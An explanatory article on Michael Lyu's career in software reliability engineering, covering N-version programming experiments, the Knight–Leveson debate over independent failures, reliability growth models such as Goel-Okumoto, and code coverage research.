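# Michael R. Lyu: a career in software reliability, from UCLA to the Chinese University of Hong Kong

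## Who is Michael Lyu, and how did his career run?

Michael Rung-Tsong Lyu is a computer scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). He became known for his work in software reliability engineering, which measures how often programs fail and looks for ways to make them fail less. As a doctoral student in the 1980s, he worked on programs that give right answers despite mistakes in their code. In 1996 he edited the *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering*. In recent years he and his students have tested AI systems for bias, unsafe answers and faulty reasoning.

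### Faults, failures and reliability

Four terms recur throughout this work, and a car park's payment machine can illustrate them. Suppose the machine calculates the length of each stay by subtracting the hour of arrival from the hour of departure. The programmer forgot that a driver may arrive before midnight and leave after it. This oversight is a *fault*, a mistake in a program's code or design. It can go unnoticed for months, because the subtraction works for everyone who arrives and leaves on the same day. Then a driver arrives at 22:00, leaves at 01:00, and gets a bill for minus 21 hours. The wrong bill is a *failure*, an occasion when a running program does not do what it should.

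Programs don't wear out the way metal parts do. According to *Software Reliability*, a reference page from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, software fails when a particular input or condition triggers a fault that has been in the code since someone wrote it. How often a program fails therefore depends on how people use it as well as on its faults.

This is why the definition of *software reliability* includes conditions. It is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *Introduction*, the first chapter of Lyu's handbook, takes the definition from a 1991 American national standard. If 100 cars a day use the car park, one driver in a thousand stays past midnight, and drivers come and go independently, the chance of a week without failure is $0.999^{700}$, or about 50%. In an office district, where perhaps one driver in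 100,000 stays that late, the same machine with the same faulty code has a chance above 99%.

*Fault tolerance* is the ability of a system to keep working correctly despite its faults. A parking machine would have some fault tolerance if it rejected every negative length of stay and recalculated it from the full dates. The subtraction would still be faulty, but the driver would pay the right amount. In his early research, Lyu studied a more expensive method, in which separate teams each write the whole program and the system chooses a result by a vote among the versions' outputs.

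### Nine years, four employers

Lyu earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from National Taiwan University in 1981, then a master's from the University of California, Santa Barbara. His CV, CUHK's *Michael R Lyu*, lists the master's as electrical and computer engineering, December 1984, while his home page, CUHK's *Michael R. Lyu*, lists it as computer science, 1985. He then did his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), under Algirdas Avizienis, one of the founders of research on fault-tolerant computing. Before finishing in May 1988 with a thesis on multi-version software, he also coordinated two experiments in which hired programmers wrote aerospace programs.

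His first job was at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA laboratory that the California Institute of Technology runs in Pasadena. From 1988 to 1990 he managed research there on software quality assurance and reliability for projects across the laboratory. One task was to produce technical guidelines on software availability (the share of time a system is ready for use) for NASA's space station programme. He also edited the proceedings of a 1989 meeting on reliability measurement that JPL held with AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, and he helped start the field's own conference the following year.

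The University of Iowa hired him in 1990 as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering and co-director of a laboratory for parallel processing and software engineering. His subjects there included fault-tolerant computing and the interaction between hardware and software. He continued to work with JPL, consulting on a graphical tool for reliability modelling in 1992 and 1993.

By then he had gone back to industry. From 1992 to 1995 he worked at Bellcore, the research company that the regional American telephone companies shared after the break-up of AT&T. His work there leaned towards testing. In 1994 he published two papers with J.R. Horgan and S. London on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests has run. One of them presented a tool for measuring it. *Software Fault Tolerance*, the first of the two books he edited for a general engineering readership,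 came out in February 1995.

From 1995 to 1997, he worked at Bell Laboratories on distributed systems, software architecture and fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to see how a system responds. The laboratory passed from AT&T to Lucent Technologies during his time there. The handbook appeared during this period, and from 1996 he also taught part-time in a graduate programme in software reliability engineering at the University of Maryland.

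CUHK appointed him associate professor in 1997 and full professor in 2002. Since 2020 he has been Choh-Ming Li Professor of Computer Science and Engineering, a named chair. The dates of his degrees and American posts come only from his CV and home page. His CUHK department profile repeats the home page nearly word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation. The 1997 date has a little more support, because when he became a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2015, a CUHK announcement quoted him as having worked there for almost 18 years.

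### The Hong Kong years beyond reliability

After the handbook, Lyu continued to publish steadily on reliability models but also worked on other subjects. His CUHK CV lists papers up to 2008 on finding text in video, wireless sensor networks, web spam and predicting where proteins bind to each other. From 2000 he directed a CUHK laboratory for video over the internet and wireless networks.

His total number of papers has also grown quickly. HKAE's *Fellows*, the membership pages of Hong Kong's academy of engineering, credits him with 660 papers by the end of 2023, and the home page now has more than 800. If the two counts follow the same rules, he has added close to 50 papers a year. That is the output of a large research group, so the total is a poor guide to how much he contributed to any one paper.

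Some of the best-received work from this period concerns recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Such a system starts from a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. A few cells hold ratings, and the system predicts the rest. Matrix factorization, a standard method, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list approximates the known rating. The same multiplication then fills the empty cells, but the method works badly for people who have rated almost nothing.

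Lyu and his co-authors turned to those people's social ties for the missing information. *SoRec* (2008) fits each user's numbers to both the ratings and the network of who trusts whom, so the network gives some evidence of a person's taste even when they have few ratings. *Learning to Recommend with Social Trust Ensemble* (2009) predicts a rating by blending the user's own taste with the tastes of the people that user trusts. *Recommender systems with social regularization* (2011) adds a penalty to the fitting procedure when the numbers of two friends differ widely. According to the CUHK home page, each of the three papers won a test-of-time award eleven years after publication. Conferences give this award to old papers that are still influential.

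*Experience Report: System Log Analysis for Anomaly Detection* (2016) is closer to his old subject. A log is a running system's line-by-line record of its own operation, and a big system produces far more lines than anyone can read. The paper compared automatic methods of searching logs for abnormal stretches, which may be signs of a failure. In the car-park example, the operator would learn about the bill for minus 21 hours from the machine's records before the driver complained. In 2019, the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE) chose this paper and the coverage tool from the Bellcore period as highlights of its first 30 years. Lyu's own list is the source for these paper awards and the test-of-time awards.

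### Fellowships and awards

The evidence for the three fellowships is better, and all three were awarded for the same part of his work. IEEE (2004) elected him a fellow for "contributions to software reliability engineering and software fault tolerance". Its board of directors confers the grade by invitation, and the new fellows in any year may not exceed 0.1% of the voting members. There were 260 new fellows in 2004. The Chinese University Bulletin's *University Members Honoured* (2004) added that he was the first scientist from greater China to become an IEEE fellow in software engineering, but this claim does not appear in IEEE's own booklet.

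Lyu next became a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The citation, which appears in a CUHK (2006) announcement and in Lyu's CV, is for "distinguished contributions to the fields of software engineering and dependable computing", and it mentions reliability engineering and fault tolerance in particular. CUHK announced the fellowship in December 2006, but Lyu dates it to 2007, probably because of the AAAS calendar. NIH (2006), reporting on its own researchers in a class of the same size, 449, expected the names to be published that November and the certificates to follow the next February.

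A section's steering group, the chief executive, or three existing fellows can nominate someone for an AAAS fellowship. If fellows make the nomination, at least two of them must work outside the candidate's institution. A steering group reviews the case, and the association's council votes on it. AAAS (2009) described these rules two years after Lyu became a fellow.

In 2015, the ACM made him one of 42 new fellows, "for contributions to the theory and practice of software reliability engineering". Jim Horning, who once chaired the selection committee, described on an ACM blog how it works. The committee can't put candidates forward itself, so each one needs a nominator and five endorsers. It has no annual quota and judges candidates against a shared, admittedly subjective idea of what the top 1% of members looks like. Horning wrote in *Making the Case For an ACM Fellow* that about a third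 of the cases are clearly good enough, a third clearly aren't, and most of the discussion goes to the rest. A guide for nominators in Communications of the ACM warns that few committee members will know the candidate's specialty well, so the decision depends almost entirely on the nomination and endorsements.

A fellowship of this kind is good evidence that established people in the field were willing to vouch for Lyu in writing. It is weaker evidence about any particular result, since the citations are only a line or two long and name no results. ACM's citation came seven years after *SoRec* but mentions only reliability engineering, the subject he had brought with him to Hong Kong.

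The IEEE Reliability Society named Lyu an Engineer of the Year for 2010. The award recognises contributions from the last few years, and the candidate's superior should submit the nomination (Sacks, 2022, *Annual Reliability Society "Engineer of the Year" Award*), so it is a narrower honour than a fellowship. The other winner that year was Bret Michael of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and the school's news item about him independently confirms Lyu's award.

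In 2020 the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave its Guanghua prize to Lyu and 40 other people. The Croucher Foundation, a Hong Kong science charity that had given him a fellowship in 2008, reported in *Croucher engineers shine in Guanghua Engineering Science and Technology Prize* (2020) that industry had adopted his inventions in telephone systems, cloud platforms and smartphones. The foundation named no products, and neither does his home page, which mentions more than 50 industrial projects. His industrial work may well be as extensive as these sources suggest, but outsiders have little evidence to check this against.

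Hong Kong's Research Grants Council named Lyu a Senior Research Fellow in July 2024. According to CUHK (2024), the fellowship provides about HK$8 million over 60 months for relief teachers and a project on large language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) for working with program code.

Lyu's latest honour is membership of the Software Engineering Academy, which SIGSOFT, ACM's special interest group on software engineering, opened in July 2026. Slides by the group's chair, Chechik (2026), in *SIGSOFT50*, list him among the first 80 members. CUHK's *Prof. Michael R. Lyu Elected to the Inaugural Class* (2026), his department's announcement, describes this as an election. But ACM SIGSOFT says it chose the founding class from people of established standing, including ACM Fellows in software engineering and past winners of its research award, and that annual elections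 from community nominations will come later. Lyu was therefore probably included more because of his 2015 fellowship than because of any new assessment of his work since then.

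## Can separately written programs cover for each other's errors?

Engineers protect hardware against breakdowns by duplicating it. If one of three identical circuits burns out, the other two outvote it. Copying a program doesn't protect against its faults, because every copy has them, so three machines running the car park's program would all print the bill for minus 21 hours.

*N-version programming*, which Avizienis and L. Chen proposed at UCLA in the late 1970s, uses different programs instead of copies of one. Powell, Arlat and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Dionysius Lardner's analysis of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers in the early 19th century. N teams, without contact with one another, each write a complete program from the same specification, a document that describes what the program must do and, as far as possible, leaves open how. All N programs then run side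 by side on the same inputs, and a voting program compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose that each of three versions fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and that the failures are independent, meaning that one version's failure on an input makes failure by the others no more likely. The majority is wrong when exactly two versions fail, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

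$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is about 0.0003, so three programs that each fail once in 100 runs would together fail about three times in 10,000 runs.

Now suppose all three teams forgot about midnight, so all three versions fail on one input in 1,000. Suppose each version also fails independently on 0.009 of the remaining inputs. Each program alone still fails on about 1% of inputs, so testing the programs one at a time would show no change. But the system now fails on $0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.00024$, or about 0.0012 of inputs, four times as often as before. Even if the teams fixed every other mistake, the rate would only drop to 0.001. The value of the method therefore depends mainly on how often the versions fail together.

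### The UCLA rules

In the summer of 1985 NASA paid 40 programmers at four universities to write 20 versions of a navigation program. The program had to estimate a craft's acceleration from eight sensors and detect when any of them had failed. Lyu gives his title as "site-coordinator", which suggests that he ran the work at one of the universities. According to Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, each team sent in an average of about 150 questions about the specification, and several versions had nearly identical faults because their programmers had misunderstood it or the problem. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which appears to describe the same programs, reports more encouraging results. It lists 61 distinct faults, with under 12% showing any positive correlation between versions. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and the two difficult ones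 both came from ambiguities in the specification.

Two years later Lyu supervised a project for Honeywell in which 12 programmers, in teams of two, wrote an automatic landing program in six programming languages. The project was the first trial of the UCLA group's "design paradigm", a set of rules for running such projects. Lyu's thesis, "A Design Paradigm for Multi-Version Software", followed the next year.

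Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, lists the method's main elements as diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules isolating the teams from each other. Using six programming languages was one way to force diversity. The teams communicated with a coordinator. When a question revealed a problem in the specification, the coordinator sent the correction to every team and checked that each had acted on it. These corrections mattered because isolated teams can still misread the same sentence in the specification.

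The specification also named *cross-check points*, where the versions had to submit intermediate results for comparison. A disagreement there shows that at least one version is wrong. It needs to be investigated rather than settled by majority vote, because two versions with the same fault will outvote a correct one. If every version has the same fault, the comparison won't reveal it, so the protocol has to catch the misunderstanding earlier.

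Bishop reports that only two of the 93 known faults in the project's six programs were common faults arising from the specification. Illegible text caused one, and a failure to respond to a specification change caused the other. The group changed its rules to prevent both.

In *Improving the N-version programming process through the evolution of a design paradigm*, Lyu and He (1993) tried the revised rules on a corrected version of the landing specification, with 40 students in 15 teams. This time the average team asked only 11 questions. Bishop analyses 12 of the resulting versions. After a first acceptance test, seven had no known faults, and voting among groups of three versions made failures about 13 times rarer than with a single version. After a second test, 11 of the 12 had no known faults, and nobody found any more faults that came from the specification.

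These are good results, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the rules. The 1987 teams had already found many of the specification's problems, and the new acceptance tests were much more thorough than those in earlier experiments. Only one of the 12 versions was still faulty, so in any group of three, the other two would outvote it. A single program picked at random would also have had an 11 in 12 chance of being fault-free.

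### Knight and Leveson's objection

The best-known challenge to the method came before the Honeywell project. In 1986, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published an experiment that tested independence directly. Twenty-seven students at the two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students tested their own work, and each program then had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson varied the sets so that the screening wouldn't filter out the faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs, generated with frequencies that people at Boeing considered realistic.

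The programs were individually quite good. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, as Knight and Leveson later pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for this problem, and said that other problems might turn out differently.

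Teams without any contact might still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Bishop credits this theory to Eckhardt and Lee. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each team has an even chance of getting any hard input wrong, and that nobody fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or a hundred times as many.

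Avizienis and his former students, Lyu among them, replied that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. In a 1988 paper, Avizienis and Lyu objected that the specification was only six pages long, compared with 64 at UCLA, so the problem left little room for diversity. They added that the students had worked alone on a class project, without a required communication protocol, and that the testing seemed inadequate. They also had their own data from the Honeywell project, where there was only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance and one among the 11 found afterwards.

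Nearly five years after first presenting their experiment, Knight and Leveson replied bluntly that counting identical faults is irrelevant because a vote compares outputs. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for the Honeywell programs, so it had no test of independence to compare with Knight and Leveson's. They also said that their own teams had worked under the same isolation rules, with some of the programmers 3,000 miles apart, and that every correlated failure involved versions from both universities.

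Knight and Leveson also reversed the argument about the specification. They said the UCLA document was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, which left the programmers less freedom to differ. The UCLA group's own report conceded that one part of the program had been overspecified. It also told programmers not to introduce "underground" variables, meaning stored values that the cross-check points could neither check nor correct. Knight and Leveson concluded that the Honeywell designs were practically identical, so it was no surprise that comparing them had exposed few identical faults.

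The evidence favored Knight and Leveson on the central question of whether separately written programs fail independently. A group using the NASA programs, which were written by a method much closer to UCLA's, also found that failures were not independent. The group included John Kelly, a former student of Avizienis and a critic of the 1986 experiment.

The critics had a stronger case when they doubted that the launch problem was typical, though for a reason they hadn't given. Bishop points out that its specification combines many conditions with "or". An error in one of these conditions affects the output only when all the others are false. That happens on the same inputs in every version, so unrelated faults cause failures together. The launch problem may therefore be close to a worst case.

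Bishop's review is a shortened chapter from *Software Fault Tolerance*, which Lyu edited in 1995. The book also has chapters by Avizienis on N-version programming, by Lyu and J.B. Dugan on modelling the dependability of such systems, and by Brian Randell and Jie Xu on recovery blocks, in which a system checks a program's result and runs another program if the check fails. Lyu had been a party to the dispute, but his book includes Bishop's judgement that Knight and Leveson "did a service to the computing community as a whole".

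### The Hong Kong experiment

In spring 2002 Lyu's group set the NASA navigation problem again, for 34 teams of four undergraduates at CUHK. Lyu, Huang and colleagues describe the 12-week course project in *An Empirical Study on Testing and Fault Tolerance for Software Reliability Engineering*. By the end, all 34 programs had passed 1,200 acceptance tests. The teams had to save every revision of their code, so the researchers could recover mistakes that the students had since corrected. Lyu's group put these mistakes back one at a time into 21 of the programs, which produced 426 faulty versions with one mistake each.

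Of the 90,525 possible pairs of faulty programs, only 13 produced exactly the same wrong answers on the same tests. The paper counts this in favour of N-version programming. But 1,067 pairs failed on exactly the same tests, most of them with different wrong outputs. Given Knight and Leveson's argument, this larger number matters too. When two of three versions give different wrong answers, the voting program can detect an error but has no majority to follow.

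Two years later Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, ran the 34 finished programs on another 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total. Two of them failed together on 57 inputs, and three never failed on the same input. Version 34 was one of the two programs each time. It was a poor program, in which the students had hard-coded some results for a particular test case instead of calculating them.

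The paper does not compare its 57 joint failures with the number independence predicts, but its failure counts allow the comparison. Multiplying the failure rates for each pair of versions gives about 63 expected joint failures, so a test like Knight and Leveson's would not reject independence here. Individual pairs are further from the prediction. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, compared with a predicted eight, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together, compared with a predicted 17. Version 22 failed mostly when a sensor broke down during the run, while version 29 failed only in exceptional states of the system. Programs that fail under different conditions can fail together less often than independence predicts, a possibility Bishop's review had already noted. The experiment had only four faulty programs, so it can't show how common this is.

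Cai and colleagues estimate that voting among three versions gives an improvement of about 15,000 times, but they miscalculate. They divide the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, as if each pair of versions belonged to only one group. Each pair belongs to 32 groups, one for each of the remaining versions, so the corrected improvement is about 450 times, which is still large. The range of 900 to 20,000 times in the paper's conclusions relies on the same mistake.

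The mistakes made during development give more reason to doubt the method. The Hong Kong students worked 17 years after the NASA teams, in another country and another programming language, and still repeated some of their errors. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits. In both projects, shared faults were most common in the display module, the easiest part of the program. Thirteen Hong Kong versions set the display mode wrongly. Acceptance testing caught these faults before any voting took place.

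Lyu's group also had a more mature specification than NASA's programmers. Cai and colleagues attribute part of the low failure rate to this specification, along with better procedures and training. Every group of students had these advantages, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### How much voting helps

The newest evidence comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write and correct code on their own. The experiment used 23 models and three programming languages, and produced 48 versions that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, where 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. In the most common fault, programs used the circle passing through three points where the specification needed the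 smallest circle containing them. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' systems.

Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer still reduced the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. More than half of the single-version failures came from one bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their programs had the same fault.

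Voting also helped Knight and Leveson's own programs. Their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three, about 17 times lower than for single versions. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been more than 400 times lower than for single versions. For the NASA programs, Bishop puts the improvement at only four times, the rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply about 30, and Cai and colleagues give 80 to 330. The last estimate deserves less weight because it starts from a single-version failure rate more than ten times the one in Knight and Leveson's table. The evidence supports the claim that voting usually makes failures rarer, but it doesn't let engineers reliably predict by how much.

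That is a serious limitation in aviation, where the usual requirement for critical systems is no more than one failure in a billion hours. Knight and Leveson argued that nobody had shown N-version programming could guarantee this, and none of the later experiments is nearly long enough to show it. Airbus uses diverse programs more cautiously. According to Bishop, one flight-control computer monitors another that runs different software, and if they disagree by too much, the pair shuts down and another takes over. The two computers only have to detect an error, without deciding which of them is right.

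Bishop also calculates when voting is more reliable than using a single program, pessimistically assuming that faulty versions all fail alike. If half of all versions are free of faults, three versions have a fault-free majority half the time, so voting gains nothing. If 90% are fault-free, voting cuts the risk from 10% to about 3%, and at 99% it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.03%. Voting therefore helps most when the programs are already good, so developers still need to test them carefully. It can't correct an error in the specification, because versions that follow the specification perfectly will all agree on the wrong answer.

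## What does the Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering teach?

Bishop's calculation starts from a known share of fault-free programs, but a team about to release a program doesn't know whether faults remain in it or how often they will cause failures. Lyu's *Handbook of Software Reliability Engineering* (1996), a book of about 850 pages from McGraw-Hill and IEEE Computer Society Press, is mainly about how to estimate this. In its *Preface*, Lyu writes that he had looked for one book on everything he wanted to know about software reliability. He couldn't find one, so he drew up a plan and invited specialists to write the chapters.

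Thirty people, including Lyu, contributed to the handbook. Eight of them worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, as Lyu did at the time. John Musa of Bell Laboratories and four co-authors wrote about operational profiles. Bev Littlewood of City University in London co-wrote the chapter on judging predictions. Lyu wrote the introduction and co-wrote the chapters on simulation and on measuring reliability at JPL and Bellcore.

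The field already had a regular conference, ISSRE, which Lyu initiated in 1990, according to the biography in Lyu (2007), *Software Reliability Engineering*, a survey of the field and its open problems. Others were involved from the start, since Lyu's CV names two other editors of the first proceedings.

The handbook has 17 chapters. Five cover the foundations, including the mathematical models and ways of comparing their predictions. Six describe experience from AT&T, IBM, JPL, the Space Shuttle's flight software and elsewhere, and the last six cover newer techniques, such as code coverage, fault-tolerant software and neural networks. The accompanying disc holds about 40 sets of failure data from software projects and programs for analysing them, so readers could repeat much of the work.

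Two well-known computer scientists, Aho and DeMillo, wrote forewords. Aho called the book an "important milestone" and said that the field had "come of age". DeMillo predicted that it would be "the standard by which the field is measured for years to come". In the early 1980s, DeMillo had led the Defense Department's software testing and reliability team for the final trials of the Patriot missile. He recalled that the missile was nearly rejected because its developers couldn't tell how reliable it was. Forewords usually praise the book, and DeMillo worked at Bellcore, which Lyu had recently left.

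### From a target to a release

The handbook's *Introduction* gives an example of engineers leaving software out of a reliability calculation. A military computer system had to average 100 hours between failures, and its designers could expect 125.9 hours if they counted only hardware. But each of the two main programs had 300,000 lines of code, and a standard formula predicted 2.52 failures an hour for each at the start of testing. Including the programs cut the predicted average to 11.9 minutes. Testing should have raised that average a great deal, but engineers would have had to measure by how much.

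The method begins with a target, such as a 99% chance of running for an hour without failure. Ideally the customer sets it. The *Introduction* cites a survey of nine large telephone systems in which customers' quality scores fell as the number of serious failures rose, with a correlation of -0.86. The sample is small, but the result supports setting the target in terms of failures, which users notice, rather than faults in the code.

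Next the team draws up an *operational profile*, a list of the ways people use the program, each with its probability. For the car park's payment machine, it might give 97% to same-day stays with a valid ticket, 2.9% to lost tickets and 0.1% to stays past midnight. Testers then choose their tests in these proportions, so that the program fails in testing about as often as it would in use. If a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used functions have at least been tested the most. But rare uses get few tests. A run of 500 tests would have a 60% chance of including no stay past midnight.

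During testing, the team records when each failure happens, preferably in hours of running time, because calendar days include nights when the machine is idle. As programmers fix the fault behind each failure, failures should become rarer. The team uses the record to fit a *reliability growth model*, a formula that predicts how many failures will follow. Testing continues until the prediction meets the target. The team can then release the program and later compare the prediction with what users experience.

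### The Goel-Okumoto model

A. Goel and K. Okumoto published one of the most widely used growth models in 1979:

$$m(t) = a(1 - e^{-bt})$$

Here $t$ is the testing time in hours, and $m(t)$ is the expected number of failures by then. The constant $a$ is the expected number if testing went on forever. Because the model assumes that programmers remove each fault at its first failure without adding new ones, $a$ is also the expected number of faults at the start. The constant $b$ is the rate at which each remaining fault is detected, and $e$ is about 2.718.

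Suppose that $a$ is 100 faults and $b$ is 0.02 per hour. After 100 hours, $m(100) = 100(1 - e^{-2})$, so the team should have seen about 86 failures, and about 14 faults should remain. Each has roughly a 2% chance of causing a failure in the next hour, so the expected number of failures in that hour is about 0.27, and the chance of having none is $e^{-0.27}$, or about 0.76. If the team wanted that chance to be 0.99, it would have to test until about hour 264.

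Real teams have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from the failures so far. A sample table in the *Introduction* shows how shaky the estimates can be. In the first five eight-hour periods, testers see 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3 failures. The values of $a$ and $b$ that make these counts most probable imply about 154 faults in all, with 13 or 14 more failures over the next 32 hours, but only five follow. A new fit to all 72 hours gives about 30 faults, of which six remain. The earlier calculation was correct, but the failures had hardly begun to slow down, so the data gave little evidence of where the curve would level off.

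Lyu also called several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that faults are independent, that they are equally easy to find, and that repairs never introduce new ones. He added that testers seldom follow the operational profile, so the failure rate in testing may not carry over to normal use. He still thought that teams who collected their data carefully could generally get accurate estimates and know that they were accurate.

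### One failure in a billion hours

That confidence can't extend to the most demanding targets. By the Goel-Okumoto formula, a program with $a = 100$ and $b = 0.02$ meets aviation's requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours after only 1,071 hours of testing. By then the testers would probably have gone more than 800 hours without a failure, and the billion-hour figure would depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. A fault that causes one failure in a million hours would almost certainly not have shown up in testing, yet it would make the program fail a thousand times as often as the requirement allows.

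Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that neither plain testing nor growth models can establish such low failure rates in any practical amount of time. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the rate is below one failure per billion hours, a team needs about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand computers running in parallel.

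Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a program runs for 1,000 hours without failure, someone who started with no strong opinion about it should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Any much stronger claim needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the programmers worked.

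Two of these critics contributed to the handbook. Littlewood was one of its authors, and Lyu thanks Finelli in the *Preface* for reviewing. The chapter that Lyu wrote with Allen Nikora of JPL has a section on the practical limits of modelling "ultrareliability". The objection doesn't apply to a telephone exchange or a parking machine, where the target is modest enough for testers to see failures at about the target rate.

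### Which model to believe

A team with a modest target still has to choose a model. In *Applying Reliability Models More Effectively*, Lyu and Nikora (1992) counted more than 40 models and found that none worked best on every project, and that nobody could reliably tell in advance which would suit a new project. They combined existing models rather than inventing another.

Lyu and Nikora combined three models. The Goel-Okumoto model tended to be optimistic, predicting too few failures, while the Littlewood-Verrall model, in which the benefit of each repair varies at random, tended to be pessimistic. The Musa-Okumoto model, which assumes that later repairs improve a program less than earlier ones, could err either way. Lyu and Nikora tried averaging the three predictions, taking the middle one, and giving the middle one four times the weight of each of the others. They also tried a "dynamic"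 version that changed the weights during testing to favour whichever models had recently predicted best.

To compare the models, they used eight sets of failure data. Three came from a collection Musa published in 1980. The other five came from JPL: the Voyager, Galileo and Magellan spacecraft, one of Galileo's subsystems, and a satellite-tracking ground station in Alaska. Their main measure of accuracy was how much probability a model had assigned, before each failure, to the waiting time that then occurred. They also measured bias, whether the bias changed over time, and how erratic the predictions were.

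Lyu and Nikora ranked the four combinations against six single models and called a model satisfactory if its average rank was better than fourth. Only combinations were satisfactory on all measures together. Three models, all of them combinations, were satisfactory on accuracy alone, and the dynamic combination was the most accurate on almost every data set.

The comparison somewhat favoured the combinations. Lyu and Nikora had picked the three component models partly because their errors tended to cancel out in data they had already analysed, which probably included some of the same projects. The JPL records also gave calendar dates instead of running time, so they had to assume that testing proceeded steadily. They asked others to try the combinations on new data before trusting them.

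The benefit is clearer in predictions further ahead. For the Galileo subsystem, they fitted the models to the first 152 failures, which took 777 hours of testing, and then predicted the rest. The Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves were too low and the Littlewood-Verrall curve was too high, while the plain average and the dynamic combination were closer to the real count. But on the Alaska data, the Musa-Okumoto model by itself did best, with a mean squared error of 60.1, against 60.2 for the dynamic combination and 68.4 for the average.

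Neither combination made the worst long-term prediction on any of the data sets. This follows from arithmetic, because the squared error of an average can't exceed that of the worst prediction in it. Averaging protects a team that doesn't know which model to pick from relying on the worst one, though it may be a little less accurate when one of the models happens to be right.

Doing all this by hand was tedious, so Lyu and Nikora were building a tool, Computer-Aided Software Reliability Estimation (CASRE). Its users could plot their failure data, run several models from a menu and combine the results, which no other tool then allowed. They could also use sliders to set how much each measure counted in choosing the best model. The US Air Force's test and evaluation centre supported the programming, and CASRE was among the tools on the handbook's disc.

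### Does code coverage make software reliable?

Growth models measure testing in hours, regardless of what the tests do. Testing the parking machine with a thousand more same-day stays would add to its record without revealing much. At Bellcore, Lyu worked on code coverage, which might supply the missing information by measuring how much of the code a set of tests runs.

In *A Coverage Analysis Tool for the Effectiveness of Software Testing* (1993), Lyu, Horgan and London presented ATAC, a Bellcore tool for C programs, and used it to compare the testing of 12 programs from an N-version project. ATAC also checks data flow, that is, whether the tests have followed a value from where the program stores it to the points where the program uses it. A year later, in *Achieving software quality with testing coverage measures*, Horgan, London and Lyu noted that few such tools existed for standard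 languages and that large projects rarely used them. Lyu later summed up that paper by saying that high coverage brings high reliability and a low fault rate.

This can't be a general rule, because coverage only records which code has run, and a failure may also depend on the input. The parking machine's fault is in the subtraction, which every test runs, so a tester could cover all of the code with same-day stays and never see a wrong bill.

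Briand and Pfahl pointed out in *Using Simulation for Assessing the Real Impact of Test Coverage* that coverage and the number of faults found both grow as testing goes on, so they would rise together even if neither affected the other. They simulated testing in which coverage had no influence on finding faults, and concluded that the published data they examined did not support a causal link.

In his 2007 survey, Lyu lists seven studies in favour of coverage and only this one against. The count doesn't settle much, because finding a correlation repeatedly doesn't answer Briand and Pfahl's question. Lyu seems to have recognised this, since he called for experiments on whether coverage is a trustworthy sign of good testing, and for comparisons between random tests, normal use and exceptional conditions.

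Coverage can still help correct a growth model. Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001) reduced the testing time credited to any test that neither ran new code nor caused a failure. Otherwise, repetitive tests lengthen the failure-free record and make the program seem more reliable than it is. According to Lyu, models with this correction predicted failures more accurately than the originals. The correction uses coverage only to identify tests that repeat earlier ones, so it doesn't depend on coverage having any causal effect.

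### What Lyu thought unsolved in 2007

Eleven years after Aho and DeMillo declared the field mature, Lyu, the handbook's editor, wrote that software engineering had still not become a real engineering discipline and that software reliability engineering was "not yet fully delivering its promise". By then the field had more than 100 growth models. He thought their mathematics was mostly sound and the difficulty was showing that they worked on real projects.

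One weakness is that teams collect failure data in the last stages of testing, when it may be too late to change a bad design. Lyu wanted models that could predict reliability from the beginning of a project and identify the kind of development process that would reach a given reliability target. He also hoped that better designs would keep a failure in one component from spreading to others, because dependence between components makes the reliability of the whole system hard to calculate.

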